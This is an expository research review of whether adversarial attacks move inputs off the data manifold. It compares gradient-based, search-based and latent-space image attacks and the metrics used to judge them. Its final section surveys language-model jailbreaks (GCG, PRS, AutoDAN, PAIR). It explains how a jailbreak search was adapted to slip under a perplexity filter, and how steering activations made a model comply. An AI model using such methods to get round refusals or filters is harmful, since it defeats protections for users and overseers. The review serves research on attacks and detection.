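Attacks on ImageNet photographs, which have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, also leave the approximate manifold almost at right angles. They land about as far off the manifold as random noise would. The evidence from the dimpled manifold experiments is narrow, however, because the ImageNet autoencoder covered only goldfish and white sharks and was evaluated on 100 test images.

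Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, provide indirect evidence from a wider range of networks. They study transfer attacks, which use the gradient of a substitute network to attack another. They argue that ordinary attacks drift off the manifold, where decision boundaries differ between networks, so a perturbation that fools the substitute may not fool the target. If so, keeping the attack closer to the manifold should make it transfer better.

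At every step of the attack, their method applies an "anchoring" operation to the image before passing it to the substitute network. It also learns a starting point that works against several slightly altered copies of the substitute. On 5,000 ImageNet images and 12 target networks, the method raised the average success rate of 16 attack configurations from 22.52% to 39.28%. For plain PGD, the rate was 15.24% without the method, 20.21% with anchoring alone, 20.04% with the learned starting point alone and 28.59% with both.

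This does not measure where the attacks land. The default anchoring operation resizes the image, which suppresses fine pixel patterns whether or not they leave the manifold. Random resizing is also an established way to improve transfer attacks by making them less specific to the substitute model. The final adversarial example does not go through the operation, and it may be anywhere within the usual pixel budget.

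Liu and colleagues replaced resizing with image generators, which should return an image closer to the manifold. Some of these generators raised the success rate by another four to five percentage points. This gives the manifold account some support, but the generators also remove fine patterns, which could also explain the improvement.

The newest targets in these experiments include transformer designs from 2021, and plain PGD gained least against them, rising from 8.01% to 12.06% on average. Off-manifold attacks are therefore not limited to small datasets, but the transfer results do not establish how far the pattern holds for today's image models.

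### What robust training does to the gradient

The tilting and dimpled manifold accounts both predict that adversarial training turns the gradient towards the manifold, and the results from Xiao's group fit this prediction. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under pixel PGD from 5.39% to 50.18%, but under latent PGD only from 3.41% to 8.51%. Training on latent attacks raised accuracy under latent PGD to 26.66%, but accuracy under pixel PGD fell to 3.21%. The network needed training on both kinds of attack to resist both, and it then reached 49.77% under pixel PGD and 28.54% under latent PGD.

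Distances to the decision boundary show the same change. In CIFAR-10 measurements by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, the unrestricted distance was about ten times as long for the adversarially trained network as for the conventional one, but the on-manifold distance was only about 1.4 times as long. The ratio of on-manifold to unrestricted distance therefore fell from about 30 to about 4, slightly below the 5.5 expected for random directions. The adversarially trained network no longer had a bias toward off-manifold directions, though most of its gradient could still lie off the manifold.

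The change is also visible in the perturbations. Shamir's group cite a 2018 finding by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that large steps along the gradient of a robust network, called a perceptually aligned gradient, make an image resemble the target class. Shamir's group produced similar pictures from conventional networks by confining PGD to the estimated manifold. To turn a plane into a bird, the attack coloured the plane and shortened its wings. Even an unrestricted perturbation had a small, recognisable on-manifold part, which turned the grass under a plane blue, like the sea, when the target was a ship.

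On this account, robust training makes the meaningful part of the gradient visible by shrinking the noise-like part around it. But the group did not measure the gradient's direction in robust image networks. The choice of norm also affects how a perturbation looks. An $L_\infty$ step changes pixels with weak and strong gradients by the same amount, which spreads noise over the whole image, while an $L_2$ step from the same gradient concentrates on the object and its edges.

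Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD attacks on small Fashion-MNIST networks. The gradients at successive steps were about equally well aligned in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially, so this alignment is not a sign of robustness. It also does not show whether the gradient points along the manifold.

Kindermans and Staats used the curve images to check whether a perturbation that looks meaningful stays on the manifold. After noise training, pixel attacks concentrated on the part of the image that mattered for the answer, such as the place where the curve nearly crossed itself. They used the drawing program to split these perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and found that the off-manifold part still accounted for most of the ability to fool the network.

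## Do search-based attacks stay closer to the manifold?

In *Less is More*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some search-based attacks seem to land closer to the manifold than a strong gradient-based one. This is surprising because random noise leaves the manifold almost at a right angle, so an attacker who searches by adding noise has no obvious reason to stay close to it. The study follows up *Hard-label Manifolds* and compares HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and RayS, three attacks that use only the model's predicted label. The outcome depends on how coarse the attacker's changes are and how well the measurements capture distance from the manifold.

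### How the three attacks search

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate the direction of the gradient from labels alone. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes the attack, the attacker first adds random noise to the image until the model's answer changes. A binary search between the noisy image and the original then finds a point $x_b$ on the decision boundary. Around this point the attacker tries $q$ small random changes $\sigma u_i$ and averages their directions,

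$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \phi(x_b + \sigma u_i)\, u_i ,$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the model answers wrongly and $-1$ if it answers correctly. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, towards the wrong answers. The attacker takes a step that way, searches back towards the original for a new boundary point, and repeats the process.

Sign-OPT searches over directions instead of points. Let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original image to the nearest wrong answer in the direction $\theta$. This distance gives the attacker a continuous quantity to minimise, as Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, explain, but each measurement takes a binary search and therefore many queries. Sign-OPT saves queries by checking only whether a slightly different direction brings the boundary closer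 or moves it farther away:

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \operatorname{sgn}\big(g(\theta+\beta u_i) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_i .$$

The attacker can find each sign with one query by testing the point at the old distance in the new direction. The attacker then adjusts $\theta$ to shorten the distance.

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT are thus both gradient-estimation attacks. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) instead uses a plain search for the $L_\infty$ norm. Each candidate moves every pixel value by the same amount, some up and some down. The attacker flips the direction of a large block of values, keeps the flip if the boundary is now closer, and repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. On several defended models, robust accuracy was as much as 28% lower under RayS than under PGD, so a search can find errors that a gradient-based attack misses. Newer attacks still build on this design. *Low-Cost Hard-Label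 Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for example, keeps RayS's objective and discrete set of directions.

### Searching at low resolution

Garcia's group modified HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT so that the attacker draws random directions on a small grid, for example 4 by 4, and enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image. With three colour channels, a 4 by 4 grid has 48 numbers, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The change to the image is coarse, but the image keeps its full resolution.

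A coarse search makes the gradient much easier to estimate. If the boundary is nearly flat around $x_b$, the share of HopSkipJump's estimate (by squared length) that points in the right direction is about

$$\frac{2q/\pi}{2q/\pi + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions the attacker searches. With 100 queries, this is 2% for 3,072 dimensions and 57% for 48. The rest of the estimate is random. At full resolution, most of an early HopSkipJump step is therefore pixel noise, which points almost entirely off the manifold.

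However, the 57% refers only to the part of the gradient that a coarse pattern can represent, and there may be no coarse pattern within the budget that fools the model.

Coarse patterns may also be more natural. Photographs vary a lot in broad areas of light and colour, and neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. A smooth change should therefore follow the manifold more closely than independent changes to each pixel, even if the attacker learns nothing about the manifold during the search.

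### The mutual information argument

Garcia's group offer a different explanation, based on mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. They treat the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$, the true gradient $G$ and the attacker's estimate $\tilde G$ as a chain in which each depends only on the one before it. The data processing inequality then gives

$$I(\mathcal{M};\tilde G) \le I(\mathcal{M};G),$$

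so the estimate reveals no more about the manifold than the true gradient does. The group argue that the right-hand side can rise when the number of dimensions falls, which would allow the estimates to leak more information about the manifold. They call this leak a noisy manifold distance oracle.

However, the inequality gives only an upper bound, so raising the bound does not guarantee that the estimate reveals more. The group acknowledges this and notes that no matching lower bound exists in general.

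Their evidence that the bound rises comes from artificial data with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each of the $d$ coordinates equals $y$ plus normally distributed noise, and the classifier is linear. The group calculated the information per coordinate for values of $d$ from 5 to 2,000 and found that it was higher at low $d$.

This result follows largely from how the model sets the noise. The standard deviation $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so each coordinate becomes less informative as dimensions are added. When the noise is large, each coordinate carries about $1/(2\sigma^2)$ units of information about a two-valued sign. This amount falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the total over all $d$ coordinates grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Garcia's group also observe that the total rises with $d$, but more slowly than $d$.

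The model also differs from the attack, because an attacker who searches on a coarse grid changes neither the data nor the classifier. The true gradient therefore carries the same information about the manifold as before. Discarding the gradient's fine detail is a processing step, so by the same inequality it cannot add information. A coarse search can still help by making the estimate less noisy, but this affects the left-hand side of the inequality.

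The group also looked for the chain in real attacks. They fitted a linear model to the classifier's outputs at each stage of an attack and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation the linear model explains. On CIFAR-10, $R^2$ averaged about 0.77 for the 4 by 4 version of HopSkipJump and 0.26 for the original. In one example, the most influential pixels traced the outline of a ship. This suggests that an attacker can learn which parts of an image influence the classifier's output, but neither result measures how far the attacked image is from natural ones.

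### What Garcia's group measured

For distance from the manifold, the group used two proxies. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images through the features that a standard image network, Inception, calculates from them. If the features have means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, then

$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2\,(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

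Here, one set contains the adversarial examples and the other contains the original images. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) also uses a network's features, but it compares each adversarial example with its own original. Lower values on both metrics mean greater similarity.

The main experiments used 200 correctly classified images from each dataset and allowed 25,000 queries per image, which might be enough to reveal an attacker. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's prediction within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. The group calculated FID and LPIPS from the first successful example for each image.

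The table shows the results for a standard CIFAR-10 network. The success score is the area under the curve of success rate against number of queries, so attacks that succeed more often and with fewer queries score higher. The scores appear to be scaled so that RayS, which scored highest in every test, gets 1.

| Attack | FID | Success score | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.238 | 0.967 | 0.506 |
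| HopSkipJump, 16 by 16 | 0.088 | 0.950 | 0.538 |
| HopSkipJump, 8 by 8 | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.614 |
| HopSkipJump, 4 by 4 | 0.016 | 0.485 | 0.642 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.023 | 0.507 | 0.212 |
| Sign-OPT, 16 by 16 | 0.001 | 0.230 | 0.153 |
| Sign-OPT, 8 by 8 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.288 |
| Sign-OPT, 4 by 4 | 0.252 | 0.132 | 0.512 |
| RayS | 0.039 | 1.000 | 0.706 |

For HopSkipJump, FID fell steadily as the grid became coarser. The 4 by 4 version reduced FID by a factor of 15, but it also reduced the success score by about half. The group's automatic version largely avoids this trade-off by starting on a coarse grid and doubling the resolution whenever the linear model's fit deteriorates. It reached an FID of 0.030 with a success score of 0.907.

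On harder targets, coarse search sometimes improved both FID and the success score. Against a standard ImageNet network, a 16 by 16 grid lowered HopSkipJump's FID from 1.989 to 0.411 and raised its success score from 0.832 to 0.890. Against an adversarially trained one, FID fell from 1.541 to 0.312 and the success score rose from 0.344 to 0.777. Full-resolution search covers 150,528 dimensions, so making the gradient easier to estimate probably outweighed losing fine patterns.

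But lower resolution does not always reduce FID. Sign-OPT's FID on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.023 to 0.252 with a 4 by 4 grid, though the attack succeeded so rarely with that grid that the figure is unreliable. HopSkipJump's FID on ImageNet rose from 1.989 to 2.871 with a 64 by 64 grid, where its success score was high. Its FID also rose on the adversarially trained network. A 64 by 64 grid has less than a tenth as many numbers as the full image, so removing dimensions is not enough by itself to lower FID.

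### What a low FID can hide

FID compares two sets of images, so it does not measure how far any single image is from the manifold. If an attack turned each image in a set into a different image from the same set, with no repeats, every image would change completely, but the FID would be zero because the two sets would be identical. Pixel noise tends to shift all images in a similar way, which changes the set's average features. Coarse changes that differ from image to image could partly cancel out in the average, which would lower FID without moving any image closer to the manifold.

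LPIPS, which compares individual images, often moves the other way. For HopSkipJump on the standard CIFAR-10 network, it rose each time the resolution dropped. Garcia's group discounts such increases because they are within one standard deviation. But the standard deviation measures how much LPIPS varies from image to image, and the uncertainty of an average over hundreds of images is much smaller. In a separate run on 500 images, average LPIPS was 0.496 for HopSkipJump and 0.651 for the 4 by 4 version, a gap of about seven standard errors given the number of successful attacks.

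LPIPS is also an imperfect proxy because it measures distance from the original image, and an image can move far from its original without leaving the manifold. Since FID and LPIPS disagree, the conclusion about whether coarse attacks land farther from the manifold depends on which proxy one trusts.

The attacks also did not succeed on the same images. An attack with a low success rate probably fools the model mainly on images that were already close to the decision boundary, and these may need smaller changes. Changes made under the same $L_\infty$ budget can still differ in size. A change that uses the full budget on only a tenth of the pixel values has about a third of the $L_2$ length of one that uses it on all of them. Some of the differences in FID could therefore reflect differences in total change.

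The study also does not test random coarse patterns of the same size for comparison. If these gave an equally low FID, the smoothness of the changes would explain the result, and we would not need to assume that the attacker had learned anything about the manifold.

### Comparison with gradient-based attacks

The comparisons so far are all between search-based attacks. In an appendix, Garcia's group add AutoAttack, which relies mostly on gradients, and test it on 500 images with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and the same budget of 0.031.

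| Attack | Success rate | FID | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 24.0% | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| HopSkipJump, 8 by 8 | 22.0% | 0.035 | 0.735 |
| RayS | 30.6% | 0.054 | 0.822 |
| AutoAttack | 56.0% | 0.072 | 1.096 |

Measured by FID, the search-based attack RayS and the coarse version of HopSkipJump landed closer to natural images than the gradient-based AutoAttack did, but ordinary HopSkipJump, also search-based, landed much farther away. Measured by LPIPS, all the search-based attacks stayed closer to the original images than AutoAttack did.

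The success rates again make the comparison uneven, because AutoAttack fooled the network on more than twice as many images as HopSkipJump, including harder ones on which the search-based attacks failed. AutoAttack's FID of 0.072 may also be too low. The network misclassified 13.2% of the images without any attack, and the appendix gives AutoAttack's average $L_\infty$ change as 0.013, which is what the average would be if AutoAttack had changed 42.8% of the images by the full budget and left the rest alone. If the FID calculation included unchanged images, the adversarial examples differ more from natural images than the FID indicates.

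The order reverses when the attacks have no pixel budget. The appendix includes two gradient-based attacks, LPA and PPGD, that directly limit the LPIPS distance from the original. They succeeded on at least 99% of the images, with FIDs of 0.120 and 0.092. The search-based attacks had higher FIDs, at 0.305 for the 8 by 8 version of HopSkipJump, 0.355 for RayS and 1.715 for ordinary HopSkipJump. The gradient-based attacks made much larger pixel changes, with average $L_\infty$ sizes of 0.277 and 0.223 compared with about 0.06 or less for the searches, but they changed the overall distribution of image features less. An attacker with gradients can therefore also aim for a low FID by using the right objective.

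Garcia and colleagues conclude that attacks come closer to the manifold by leaving out unnecessary search dimensions, and that it matters less whether the attacker estimates a gradient or searches directly. RayS fits this account because it starts with large blocks. The HopSkipJump results on CIFAR-10 also support it, if one accepts FID as the measure of closeness.

But their figures show large differences between attacks that search the same number of dimensions. At full resolution, HopSkipJump's FID on the standard CIFAR-10 network was ten times Sign-OPT's, although both estimate gradients. On a 4 by 4 grid, Sign-OPT's FID was about 16 times HopSkipJump's. So the attack's design seems to matter too. The group did not run a gradient-based attack on a coarse grid, so they could not separate the effect of resolution from the effect of having the gradient.

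### Other comparisons of attack types

Bečková's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks* (2024), compares attacks layer by layer inside the network. For an attacked image, Bečková finds the training images that produce the most similar activity in a given layer and calculates the blend of their activity that best matches the attacked image's. Bečková then blends the same training images' pixels in the same proportions and measures how far the resulting picture is from training images of the original class and from those of the class the network wrongly predicts.

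The thesis tests four attacks on three small networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. PGD limits the $L_\infty$ norm, and the other three minimise the $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms. In all three networks, attacked images gradually moved away from their original class and towards the predicted one. In the convolutional networks, most of this shift happened in the last few layers. PGD had the largest effect.

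All four attacks in the thesis use gradients, so it does not compare gradients with search, but it does show that attacks with the same access can affect a network differently. The total size of the change does not explain PGD's larger effect. On CIFAR-10, PGD's changes had an average $L_2$ length of 1.46, compared with 2.19 for the $L_0$ attack, which altered only about ten pixels. A study that used one norm for its gradient-based attacks and another for its searches could easily mistake an effect of the norm for an effect of the search.

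The thesis's method works with blends of real training images, so it shows which class an attacked image resembles to the network, rather than how far the image is from the manifold. An image could be far from both classes, and the comparison between them would not reveal it.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested both gradient-based and search-based attacks. They attacked ImageNet photographs on 270 networks and averaged the perturbations for each photograph. With gradient-based attacks, the average looked like the object in the photograph with its contrast reversed. People shown only the average perturbation from one of these attacks picked the right class out of 20 for 80.7% of the images. Perturbations from two search-based methods, Square Attack and the One-pixel attack, showed the same reversed outlines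 once the group had averaged enough of them.

Both families therefore seem to weaken some of the same features, which people also use to recognise the object. The evidence is thinner for search-based attacks, because the group ran them on only some of the 200 photographs and judged the results by eye. Averaging also removes whatever is peculiar to a single perturbation, so it would hide any difference in how much off-manifold noise the two families add. Before averaging, a perturbation from one network looks like noise, and a classifier tested on such perturbations from gradient-based attacks recognised the original class only about as often as expected by chance.

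### Searching in a latent space

An attacker can also guide the search with a generative model instead of a coarse grid. *ManiGen* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) uses an autoencoder to look for images that stay close to the original in pixels but have a very different reconstruction. The attack follows the autoencoder's gradient and needs only predictions from the target, so it does not fit neatly into either family. It fooled undefended classifiers every time, but the altered images do not have to lie on the autoencoder's learned manifold.

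*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes a stricter method, in which an evolutionary algorithm varies the latent codes of a generative model and keeps those whose images come closest to fooling the classifier. Every image it finds comes from the generator, so it lies on the learned manifold by construction. However, these are new images rather than slight alterations of existing ones.

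Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tried to keep both the original photograph and the latent search. An encoder $E$ turns the photograph $x_0$ into a latent code. The attacker estimates the direction of the decision boundary in latent space, much as HopSkipJump does in pixel space, and searches along a semicircle for a boundary point closer to the original code. To test a code $z$, the attacker decodes it with a decoder $D$ and adds only the resulting difference to the photograph:

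$$x' = x_0 + D(z) - D(E(x_0)).$$

The attacked image keeps all the fine detail that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. It also stays within a known distance of the learned manifold. Rearranging the formula gives

$$x' - D(z) = x_0 - D(E(x_0)),$$

so, leaving aside the clipping of pixel values to the valid range, the attacked image is no farther from some decoded image than the original photograph is from its own reconstruction. This guarantee is only as good as the autoencoder. If reconstruction errors are much larger than adversarial perturbations, as they were in the dimpled manifold experiments, it rules out very little. The decoder may also produce unnatural images from codes that do not correspond to any photograph.

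Khine's group say that their method widens the search from $k$ dimensions, the size of the latent code, to as many as $2k$. The $2k$ bound applies to the differences between all pairs of decoded images. In an attack on one photograph $x_0$, $D(E(x_0))$ is fixed, so the possible results form a shifted copy of the learned manifold, which still has at most $k$ dimensions.

The attack produces images that closely resemble the originals. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs, its average $L_2$ change after 5,000 queries was 2.85, compared with 8.58 for HopSkipJump, and its LPIPS was 0.017, compared with 0.147. Against a vision transformer, its latent search made larger $L_2$ changes after 10,000 queries than CGBA, a pixel-space search (3.10 compared with 1.71), but changed the features that LPIPS uses less (0.010 compared with 0.019). Like LPIPS in the earlier comparisons,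 these figures measure similarity to the original photograph, not distance from the manifold.

Requiring the result to be a generated image can make it less like the original. On face photographs, Khine and colleagues compared their method with Latent-HSJA, which runs HopSkipJump in the latent space of a face generator and outputs the generated image. After 10,000 queries, Latent-HSJA had a similarity score of 0.811 on an identity recognition task, while their method scored 0.9999. *Hard-label Manifolds* had earlier described the results of a version of Sign-OPT that searches through an autoencoder as on the manifold but low in similarity.

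### What a fair comparison would need

A direct test would vary both the type of attack and the space it searches. Researchers would run a gradient-based attack, a gradient-estimation attack and a plain search on the same network and images, first in full pixel space, then on the same coarse grid, and then in the same latent space. If PGD on an 8 by 8 grid landed as close to the manifold as HopSkipJump on that grid, resolution would explain the results from Garcia's group. If a gap remained, how the attacker chooses each step would also matter.

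A fair test would need the same norm and stopping rule for every attack, such as stopping at the first misclassification or at a fixed $L_2$ distance. The main comparison should cover only images on which every attack succeeds, because an attack that fails on difficult images can otherwise look closer to the manifold than it is. Success rates should be reported too. Each search space would also need random perturbations of matching size as a control.

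Artificial images with a known manifold, such as the letters that Stutz's group generated, are the best place to start measuring distance to the manifold. Researchers could use them to check whether FID and LPIPS rank the attacks in the same order as the true distances before using either metric on photographs.

Experiments should also vary the number of queries. If HopSkipJump's adversarial examples approach those of a gradient-based attack as the number of queries grows, much of the difference comes from estimation error, which an attacker can reduce by making more queries.

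## Do attacks on language models show the same difference?

The image experiments could not separate the effect of having gradients from the effect of how an attack builds its candidates. Experiments on language models come closer, because researchers have run the same gradient-guided attack with and without requiring its text to look natural.

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to carry out a harmful request despite its training to refuse. A successful jailbreak is an adversarial example if refusal counts as the correct answer, but it is rarely a slight change to the original request. Attackers may add whole paragraphs or strings of symbols, and there is no agreed perturbation budget to limit how much they change.

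### Stand-ins for the data manifold

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so text has no tangent or normal directions. Researchers instead measure how improbable a text is, or how far it moves the model's internal state from its usual range.

Perplexity measures improbability under some model of language. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use a very simple one. They counted how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, which gives a probability $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ for every pair. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens is then

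$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of its seven pairs. A string full of rare pairs has a high perplexity.

Inside the model, distances make sense again. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, the token's activation, and the activation of a prompt's last token can draw on everything before it. Ordinary prompts occupy only part of this space. *TrajGuard* (2026) measures how far an activation $h$ lies from that part with the Mahalanobis distance

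$$\sqrt{(h-m)^{\top} C^{-1} (h-m)},$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the activations of benign prompts. A deviation counts for more in directions where benign prompts vary little, which are roughly the normal directions of a manifold. But the region depends on the model as well as the text, so in that respect it is closer to a perceptual manifold than to the data manifold.

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, estimate the intrinsic dimension around each prompt instead. Their estimator compares the average distance $\mu$ from a prompt to its $k$ nearest neighbours with the distance $w$ to the farthest of them. If the neighbours fill a $d$-dimensional ball evenly, $\mu$ is about $d/(d+1)$ times $w$, so that

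$$d \approx \frac{\mu}{w-\mu}.$$

The paper's version also multiplies by $k$, which changes the scale but not the order of the prompts. The group found that the measure does not work well on single tokens, whose neighbours are often words like "the", so they applied it to whole prompts, using the internal representation of a small network trained to tell several benign datasets apart. Combined with a measure of how sharply the meaning turns from one word to the next, it detected about 99% of adversarial prompts.

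A prompt far from every benign prompt can get a high dimension estimate without having more directions around it, because its neighbours are all about equally distant. If their average distance is 10.5 and the maximum is 11, the formula gives 21 whatever the true dimension. The estimator may therefore be another measure of distance from ordinary prompts.

### Unreadable and fluent jailbreaks

The best-known gradient-guided jailbreak is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes as a local search over tokens. GCG uses the gradient to find replacement tokens that are likely to bring the model closer to complying. The basic method rates tokens by their effect on the answer and doesn't check whether they fit the tokens beside them, so the result is usually a request followed by gibberish.

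Other attackers have a language model reword the request. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) classes this as a black-box attack because it needs only the target's replies. Genetic algorithms, which *JailbreakZoo* (2024) treats as a separate family, recombine and vary existing prompts and keep the most successful. The resulting prompts tend to stay readable because they are derived from readable text.

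However, an attack that uses gradients can still produce readable text. One of the two attacks named AutoDAN does this, while the other is a genetic algorithm. Below, AutoDAN means the genetic algorithm unless stated otherwise.

### How unusual is the gibberish?

Any meaningless string is unusual, so a useful test has to compare gradient-based jailbreaks with other strings of the same kind. *Between the Bars*, a 2024 workshop paper, made this comparison and found that the jailbreaks were far out of distribution for the model, even relative to strings with a very similar meaning.

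According to a reader's notes on *Between the Bars*, each comparison string was an attack with every token replaced by its nearest neighbour, so it was presumably no more readable than the attack. The model's highest next-token probability was much lower with the attack strings than with the comparison strings, so its predictions were less certain.

The two kinds of string also produced different activations. *Between the Bars* reports that unsupervised methods alone could separate them. According to the reader's notes, k-means sorted the activations into two groups without labels, and these groups mostly matched the two kinds of string.

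The difference between the groups' average activations also affected behaviour. Adding it to the activations of plain harmful requests made the model comply, and subtracting it made the model safer. The paper therefore calls these jailbreaks "bugs" that induce "features", meaning that very strange text causes an orderly change inside the model.

The separation may come from glitch tokens, a simpler cause than distance from a manifold. The attack strings often contained these tokens, which probably appear very rarely in training data. Replacing each token with its neighbour could remove many of them, and that alone might distinguish the two groups. The comparison also provides little evidence about false alarms, because a detector has to tell attacks from all kinds of ordinary prompts, not from altered copies of the attacks. In their notes, the reader dismisses the paper as noise, apparently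 written in three days, but does not explain why.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that GCG prompts resemble each other internally. It took the activation at the end of each prompt, in a middle layer, and subtracted the activation for the same request without the jailbreak. The differences clustered by type of jailbreak, and GCG prompts formed a cluster even though each had a different meaningless string. The fluent types also formed clusters, so gradient-based attacks are not the only ones with a recognisable internal effect.

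### Does fluency come from avoiding gradients?

Boreiko's group turned their perplexity measure into a filter that rejects a prompt if any window of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276. This threshold lets 99.9% of natural text through but blocks ordinary GCG prompts.

PRS attacks language models by random search, without needing gradients. It tries random token replacements and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. Maksym Andriushchenko, who also worked on Square Attack, developed it with colleagues. Like GCG's strings, those from PRS are improbable because nothing requires neighbouring tokens to fit together.

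The group then adapted each attack to the filter. For GCG, they allowed only replacements that pass the filter. The table gives average success rates on ten open models for the original attacks without the filter and the adapted attacks with it.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Where candidates come from | Success, no filter | Success, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | Token swaps that the gradient suggests | 28% | 24% |
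| PRS | No | Random token swaps | 89% | 82% |
| AutoDAN | No | A genetic algorithm | 22% | 19% |
| BEAST | No | Likely next tokens from a language model | 10% | 10% |
| PAIR | No | Rewriting by a language model | 13% | 13% |

BEAST and PAIR produce fluent text because a language model supplies their candidates, not because they lack gradients. Random search also uses no gradients, but the text it produced was improbable. An attacker with gradients can get part of the same effect by rejecting improbable candidates, and GCG kept most of its success under the constraint.

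However, adapted GCG prompts are not necessarily readable, because the filter is very permissive. It uses Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that guessed every token uniformly at random would give any text a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the filter's threshold. The gradient-based AutoDAN, whose prompts are readable, is better evidence that an attack can use gradients and still produce readable text, although *A Comprehensive Security Analysis* describes it as balancing effectiveness against readability.

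The constraint also reduces attack success more on some models than on others. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 36% to 24% and PRS's from 82% to 63%, but on Gemma-7b neither fell by more than a percentage point. How improbable an attack's text is also depends partly on the model it targets. Without the filter, PRS relied heavily on token pairs that never occurred in the trillion-token collection when it attacked Llama 2, but used more common pairs against the newer Llama 3.1.

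The success rates in the table do not show whether gradients are more useful than random search. PRS places the request inside a prepared template, which may account for much of its lead over GCG.

### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

Perplexity treats the text as the input, but an attack may leave the usual region only at some point inside the network. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, measured this at every layer. They approximated each layer's manifold with the $k$ directions in which the activations of ordinary inputs vary most. If the columns of $U_k$ are these directions, an attacked input with normalised activation $h$ has the projection error

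$$\left\|h - U_k U_k^{\top} h\right\|_2 ,$$

which is the length of the part of $h$ outside those directions. The group also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension with the two-nearest-neighbour method and divided it by the number of values in the activation.

They expected attacks to land farther off the manifold where this ratio is low, because more directions then lead away from it. The measurements mostly agreed with this prediction. In BERT and RoBERTa, encoder models that represent a whole text at once and often serve as classifiers, the ratio fell with depth and the projection error rose. In Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, decoder models that generate text token by token, the ratio rose with depth and the error fell. Three image networks followed the same pattern as the decoders.

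Most of the decoders and image networks were exceptions, with the error peaking a few layers in instead of at the first layer. The group's explanation is that the token they measured needs several layers to collect information from the rest of the input.

The comparison between encoders and decoders also mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the attack. The group attacked the encoders with TextFooler, which replaces words with others of similar meaning, and the decoders with GCG, which adds a stretch of gibberish. In either kind of model, substitutes that fit the sentence might disturb the early layers very little, while gibberish could disturb them a lot. The attacks on decoders also started from harmful requests, while the group estimated the manifold from a general dataset of prompts, so the topic may account for some of the error. Running both attacks on both kinds of model,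 with unaltered harmful requests as a control, would separate these effects.

The group's training results give the account some independent support. They trained classifiers on small, worst-case changes to the activations of the layer with the lowest ratio, which in the encoders was the last. For BERT on restaurant and business reviews, average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose from 8.0% to 75.9%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews did not fall. A method that changes the first layer reached only 10.6%. Last-layer training did little for an image transformer or Llama 2, as the theory predicts, because their ratios are lowest near the input.

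It also helped small classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. On one dataset, the original classifiers missed every harmful prompt when GCG strings were added, while the retrained ones recognised between 97.5% and 100%. On a larger dataset, the retrained classifiers recognised between 39.5% and 96.8%, depending on the model.

### Overlapping activations

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, analyzed 32,507 prompts and found that small samples partly explained why some early studies seemed to find a clear border inside a model between benign and harmful prompts, which jailbreaks could cross. With 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated benign from harmful activations, and most jailbreaks fell on the benign side. With thousands of prompts, no straight line separated them, and half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts.

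The larger study tested seven attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on one model, Vicuna-7B. Activations for benign and harmful prompts overlapped in most layers, but jailbreaks shifted activations out of the harmful region into separate areas. The shift was strongest in the early and middle layers. Both unreadable and fluent attacks caused it, so a jailbreak can look like normal text and still produce unusual activations. However, these conclusions are based on projections onto a few dimensions, which can hide or exaggerate separation.

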